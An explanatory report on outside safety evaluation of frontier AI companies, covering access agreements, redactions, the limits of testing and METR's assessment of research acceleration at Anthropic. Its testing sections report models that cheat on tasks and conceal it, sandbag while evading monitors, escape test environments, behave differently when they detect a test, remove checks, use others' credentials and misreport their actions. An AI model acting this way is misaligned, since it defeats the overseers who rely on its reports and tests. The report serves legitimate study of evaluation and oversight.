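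The top two levels depend on technology and institutions that don't yet exist in usable form. AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the company being audited, and a trustworthy account of all the computing that company does, so that it can't hide a large training run. AAL-4 adds chips that can produce proof of what they have run, destructive tests on hardware samples to check for tampering, and several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers. The 2027 dates assume that heavy investment begins soon.

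Money is a smaller obstacle, since a frontier developer could easily afford an audit at any level. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year.

### The September pledges and the October negotiations

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on September 12 that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding outsiders' access, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document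 that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't explain how to carry it out.

In private negotiations, however, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The Reuters article, published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, also cites a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position in some of the talks had changed by October 8.

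Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

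More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, the evaluator METR published its own conditions. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

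### What Anthropic agreed to

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic set up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact parts of their reports and they can publicly object to the redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

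METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the scheme. It can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This matters because outsiders with search access may not know what to search for.

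SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business owned by Accenture. It has described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage.

Reports differ on whether METR can see some of Anthropic's confidential information. According to NDTV, customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (the design of their networks) are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged material and certain architectural details, which would allow METR to see them but not publish them. The difference matters most for architecture, because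 a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears in readable notes. An assessor who can't see the design has a harder time judging how well anyone can supervise the model.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security vendor Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process behind them. He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would struggle to keep up with the documents and that something would go unreviewed. Krell states no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but his point about numbers is sound. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

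### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its agreements with outside assessors on November 16. It assigned each assessor a subject and gave it only the material needed for that subject. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this material can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the relevant researchers.

The best-documented outside assessment is Apollo Research's at OpenAI. A team of six will spend four months there examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal it. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*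 (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot make redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR will sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

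Goodfire, which specialises in studying what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI watch and debug its training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
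|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | More limited | Selected models, checkpoints, data, records and researchers |
| Approval to publish | Not needed | Needed | Needed for what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
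| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories; METR can object publicly | Anthropic approves the report | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. As he reads it, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. In its announcement, OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House Accord and, he noted, didn't mention what Altman had said in September. Mowshowitz worries that the company is retreating from the stronger commitment, though he hopes the pilot will lead to it. According to his article, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

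OpenAI describes the access as deep and calls the four agreements a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. It also argues that the arrangement should depend on the question, since some questions require long periods on site with sensitive systems and others require only a released model or public documents.

METR's remit at OpenAI covers one training run. That is a reasonable way to organise assessments, but it isn't employee-level access, because an employee who notices something odd in an unrelated project can usually follow it up. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in the access they give than their labels for it suggest. OpenAI is opening up training records that outside testers have rarely seen, and Anthropic had put only one organisation in its top tier.

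Both arrangements offer much of the material that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, such as logs, internal documents and conversations with staff. Neither gives an assessor the AAL-3 power to examine any system, process or decision. OpenAI's agreements also cover too narrow a subject to support a conclusion about the company as a whole, which is the purpose of the higher levels.

### When employees talk to assessors

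Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team at OpenAI ignored an alarm. Apollo can report this if the logs confirm it. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI to formally attest that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer said.

This rule gives OpenAI a say over some of the best evidence about internal use and compliance with company policy. OpenAI can also choose whom assessors interview, a power Mother Jones criticised. The rule guards against publishing employees' mistakes or gossip, but Apollo could instead look for a second witness or label a claim as unconfirmed.

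The rule came soon after a dispute over employees' contact with outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack.

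Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed his dismissal on how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

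OpenAI rejects these accounts. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal had reported, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

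Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the researchers say they haven't seen specific allegations. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Their other worry, that colleagues would be afraid to talk, is harder to check. Employees who have seen a colleague lose his job after working closely with METR may well be careful about what they tell its assessors, whatever the reason for his dismissal. Private interviews, one of METR's October conditions, would partly protect them.

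### The case for limits

Developers seeking trillion-dollar valuations have valuable training methods to keep secret, and an embedded evaluator might take what they learn to a rival. In the October negotiations, the ideas for preventing this included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second idea would further limit the already small pool of evaluators. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have had to choose between them if the ban had covered whole organisations.

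Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation with employee-level access to a frontier developer would be a much more attractive target.

METR (2026) says that it protects confidential information by requiring staff to log in with phishing-resistant credentials, restricting most of its services to approved devices, and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. These measures reduce the risk of theft, but they can't stop an evaluator from remembering an idea.

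Some details are dangerous whoever publishes them. A full description of a gap in OpenAI's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit the gap, at least until OpenAI fixed it. Customers also have an interest in keeping their data private, as lawyers do with their advice.

These reasons justify limits on publication better than limits on access. An assessor can examine a secret without publishing it, and Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that the auditors may not see directly. Disputes are harder when information is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might explain both why a model is so capable and why nobody can follow its reasoning.

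### What companies have taken out

A redaction right is a company's contractual right to remove information from an outsider's report. Its use can be fairly harmless. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist about OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions.

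A company can also redact findings that are central to a report. Anthropic did this in METR's later investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was free to disclose this, so readers could treat the public version with caution, but they couldn't check the reasoning.

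That freedom is recent and not universal. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. One researcher each from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research had escorted access to internal code, documentation and some staff. The two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what was redacted.

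What assessors can publish also depends on whether information is private or public by default. For its spring report on several companies, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and could disclose only the non-public information that the company then approved. Under Anthropic's October terms, METR can publish information unless it falls into a defined category, so Anthropic has to identify a reason for each removal.

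Even assessors who work under good terms may still want to be invited back. METR and Redwood also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the investigation grew to six days over three visits. The investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that they had weighed the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident when drafting and editing the report.

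## How much can a passed test prove?

A passed test shows that a model behaved acceptably in the situations its testers tried. Testers with more time and better access could run more trials, write harder questions and study records of real use. They would still struggle with extremely rare faults, with models that recognise a test or cheat on it, and with problems that appear only when many AI agents work together.

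### Rare failures

Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and it never fails. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

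A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 3% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs (1 − 0.9999^300). The model would therefore pass the test about 97% of the time, yet the fault would occur about 100 times in a million uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once or more, the tester would need about 30,000 runs.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate that is still plausible | Failures per million uses at that rate |
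|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Rates this low matter in practice. OpenAI estimated that, even without the company's other protections, 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. Apollo saw Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The same test with only 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of missing the behaviour.

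Apollo managed 10,000 runs in a three-day assessment, so repeating a short task enough times is mostly a matter of computing power. Long tasks are harder to repeat. One attack chain in OpenAI's browser experiment took 41 hours, and 30,000 repeats would total more than 1.2 million hours.

Even very large samples can miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examined about 700,000 samples of real use. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of the samples. The rule of three gives a lower figure, about 0.0004%, but it assumes that a single occurrence is enough for detection. The researchers assumed that their auditing process might overlook a fault until it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown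 faults. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of a million.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one scenario 300 times provides strong evidence about that scenario but little about any other. The calculations also assume that nobody is trying to cause the failure. An attacker who finds the one request in 10,000 that works can send it again and share it with others.

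Better access can make tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the misbehaviour in those replies with what happened after release. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

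The method also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't do this kind of test with current data, because users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of older conversations as a substitute. Predictions from the public data were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data, but were still good enough for a rough check. An evaluator working inside the company could do better if the company let it use the real records.

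### Weak elicitation and worn-out tests

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They may give it better tools, more time or several attempts, or test a version that doesn't refuse. When elicitation is weak, a low score understates what the model can do. Refusals alone left a 27-point gap between the lowest and highest estimates of Astra's hands-on laboratory knowledge.

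The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Gray Swan estimated a success rate of 8.5% for attacks on Astra, with 15 attempts allowed at each scenario. If every attempt had the same chance, a single attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time. Some scenarios are probably easier than others, so the real single-attempt rate may be higher, but it would still understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

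Testers can also stop too early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that took an hour to find a way out of its restricted test environment, whereas earlier models had given up. Testers who stopped after half an hour would have recorded that the model stayed inside.

Testers can learn much more about a model when they have more time and access. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version of the model, another version that OpenAI called "railfree", the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. But testers can't know that they have reached a model's limit, because a better method might always get more out of it. A capability score is therefore evidence of the minimum a model can do, but only weak evidence of what it can't do.

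Other tests have become too easy to measure current models. OpenAI used several versions of HealthBench, a set of health questions, to compare Astra with four of its earlier models. On HealthBench Consensus, all five scored between 95.1 and 95.6, so the test could hardly distinguish them. On the harder HealthBench Professional, their scores ranged from 51.8 to 64.7.

OpenAI has also dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models did too well on them. Astra scored 99.99% on one of the tests OpenAI still uses. A near-perfect score shows that the model resists the attacks in the test well, but it leaves almost no room to detect improvement in the next model and can't show how either model would handle a new kind of attack. Testers can write harder questions if they have enough time.

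### Models that know they are in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a passed test misleading, since the model may behave differently when it does not detect a test.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early attempt, with Apollo Research, to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other goal. The researchers trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results. Training could have made the models more honest or better at noticing when their honesty was being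 tested, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own transcripts in a fresh session and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests, and mistook 5.38% of the real conversations for tests. It often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

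A model that recognises a test doesn't always mention it. In 16% of samples from Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its alignment was being tested, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. Sol may have recognised the tests less often, or mentioned them less often when it did.

The effect on behaviour can go in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real work. All six respected the warnings less often in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models voiced awareness of a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 23% of real cases. These figures are from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

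Pass rates depended on the model's guess about the test's purpose. Models that correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings passed 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that guessed it measured resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The study covers only six models from one company, and it matches test cases to real ones only approximately.

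In a small experiment, one of Anthropic's models behaved better when told it was in a benchmark, which is the more worrying pattern. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence to the instructions that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same sentence only reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is at least compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence also hinted at what the test was for.

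Awareness can also distort comparisons between models. In the Fable figures, the newer model looks 23 points better without the added sentence and 46 points better with it. A regulator that saw only the second comparison would think the improvement was twice as large.

More access can reduce this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulations based on real ChatGPT conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real use. Simulating tool use is harder, because another AI model has to invent plausible tool responses. Williams and colleagues made these simulations more realistic by giving the simulator the original transcript and a copy of the code, among other things. A model asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones then did no better than chance.

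That success may not last. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next. Testers with generous access would have to keep improving their simulations and checking them against real use. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

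A model could also do badly on purpose. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks them, though the finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being pushed to.

### When a model cheats

METR measures a model's abilities by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

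| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring a cheated attempt has a problem. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for something other than doing the task. Excluding cheated attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR considered none of the resulting figures a robust measurement. By comparison, when METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, its estimates for recent models fell by no more than 20%.

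METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and OpenAI's own scores from other tests. The evaluation also shows the limits of access, since METR had the model's raw notes and a version without the usual restrictions. A larger set of long tasks that are hard to cheat on would help more, but building one takes time, and the next model may find new ways to cheat.

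Sol's open misbehaviour reassured METR in one respect. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misconduct, which suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR's evaluators couldn't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and said they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

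### One model and many agents

Most tests examine one model working on one task. Customers and developers increasingly use systems in which many copies of a model work together, with tools, for hours or days. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a test of one component as a test of the whole system.

Running more agents is enough to raise the chance of a serious fault. If each agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of one, 1,000 independent agents have about a 10% chance of producing at least one. Agents that exchange messages aren't independent, and one agent's mistake may spread to others. In the Hugging Face attack in July, agents worked together in ways their developer hadn't intended.

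OpenAI has since started testing for this. On difficult hacking exercises like those involved in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about contacting other agents in 43% of sampled runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. In OpenAI's message-board test, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the improper instructions 52% of the time. But OpenAI said none of these tests measured how often agents working for the same user communicate with each other, even though its staff had noticed them doing so.

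Tests can also miss failures that arise during long tasks. When OpenAI used its long-running model internally, it found failures that its existing tests had missed, including sequences of actions that looked acceptable one at a time but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Running the old tests for a few more weeks would probably not have helped much, because they were designed for shorter tasks. Limited use under close monitoring revealed the problems, but only after the model had caused some of them.

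Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, told NPR that researchers hadn't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems properly. She said that moving from one model to a system of several agents adds more sources of variation, and that "it's a mess". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to know whether results meant much outside the specific settings of a test.

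### When tests stop a release

Evaluators still think their work is useful. Mallen told NPR that there was now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence about safety. Tests can also help compare models even when their absolute scores are wrong. OpenAI noted that in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use.

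A failed test is often more informative than a passed one, because a single failure proves that a fault exists. OpenAI now gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for such failures by changing tasks and trying again. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in their way and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Testers now know these things can happen, but they still need to find out how often they happen in real use.

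The clearest example of tests changing a decision is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI shelved the model in late September after internal tests found that it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and didn't always report its actions accurately. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

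Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A company interested only in performance could have counted the persistence as progress and released the model. The tests gave OpenAI a reason to hold it back shortly before its annual developer conference.

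These were OpenAI's own tests, however, and OpenAI decided what counted as good enough. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports Jain's statement that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them. Without the names or the scores, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether another developer would have released it with the same results.

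## What has deeper access revealed that public reports did not?

The clearest case is METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR read the private version of the report, spent eleven weeks with internal data and staff, and concluded that describing the speed-up as roughly twofold would have been more informative. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its summer models was low, and it has confirmed much of Anthropic's earlier reports.

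### Measuring the speed-up

A company that uses its models to build better models may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than outsiders expect. Tests of a released model give little warning of this, because the evidence is in training records, unreleased models and how staff work.

METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers did the assessment between August 12 and October 29, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow progress down.

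According to METR's list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and training efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of code changes, and internal surveys and analyses. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met METR often and collected data for it. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's own test scores.

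The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate was that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | What the range allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
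| Benchmark analysis under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The choice of assumption |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it | Benchmarks, interviews and evidence the public can't see |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of models or for different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and under those that give the lowest estimate, progress has barely accelerated. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't settle whether Anthropic's pace has doubled. METR also used other evidence to reach its overall judgment, and its team was not unanimous.

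The comparison itself is also open to doubt. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which could make the later increase look larger. The index favours tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and progress on those may not carry over to open-ended work.

The unreleased models made the biggest visible difference to the analysis. Mowshowitz explains that, from public models alone, a reader could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. METR could add three newer models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. With the newer models included, a lasting change in pace looked more plausible than a single jump.

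METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

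METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a shorter investigation could easily have reached a different conclusion.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also measured perceived productivity, not the pace at which models improve.

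Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the two could fit together. She works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
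2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't grow any faster, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling overall progress then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the necessary increase might be about tenfold.

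Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it explains why a large gain in productivity may produce a much smaller gain in the models. Suppose better methods normally account for a share *s* of progress, and AI multiplies researchers' labour by *L*. Without the third step, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1 + *s*(√*L* − 1). Cotra's figures of 2.5 to 3 imply that *s* is between one half and two-thirds, so doubling researchers' labour would speed up overall progress by only 20 to 30%.

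Outsiders could infer from public data that Anthropic's researchers had become much faster, but would have struggled to infer how much faster the models were improving. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used published figures to argue that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and his calculation assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Even if he was right, doubling researchers' output would much less than double progress.

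### Three descriptions of the same speed-up

Anthropic's risk report, published on August 14, covers the period to July 15. METR compared the public and private versions in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it released alongside the larger assessment. The wording below comes from Brinsa's account.

| Version | How it describes the speed-up |
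|---|---|
| Public report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | The central estimate is just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's reading | One leading indicator in the private report implies 1.97, so "roughly two" is more informative than "less than two" |

Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2, so the public wording was consistent with it. Anthropic also had some reason to be cautious, because it thought the estimate was probably too high. But someone who reads only that the factor is not yet 2 can't tell whether it is 1.2 or 1.97, and wouldn't learn that the company thought it might already have passed 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly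 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The public version did include a warning. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement. A careful official would have noticed this doubt but couldn't have known how close the company's own estimate was to 2.

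The number 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's policy. As Cotra describes the July version, Anthropic meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. This appears to be the early-warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed with its July models. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

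METR's figures can't quite settle that dispute because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in METR's comparison period, the ratio under the policy would be lower.

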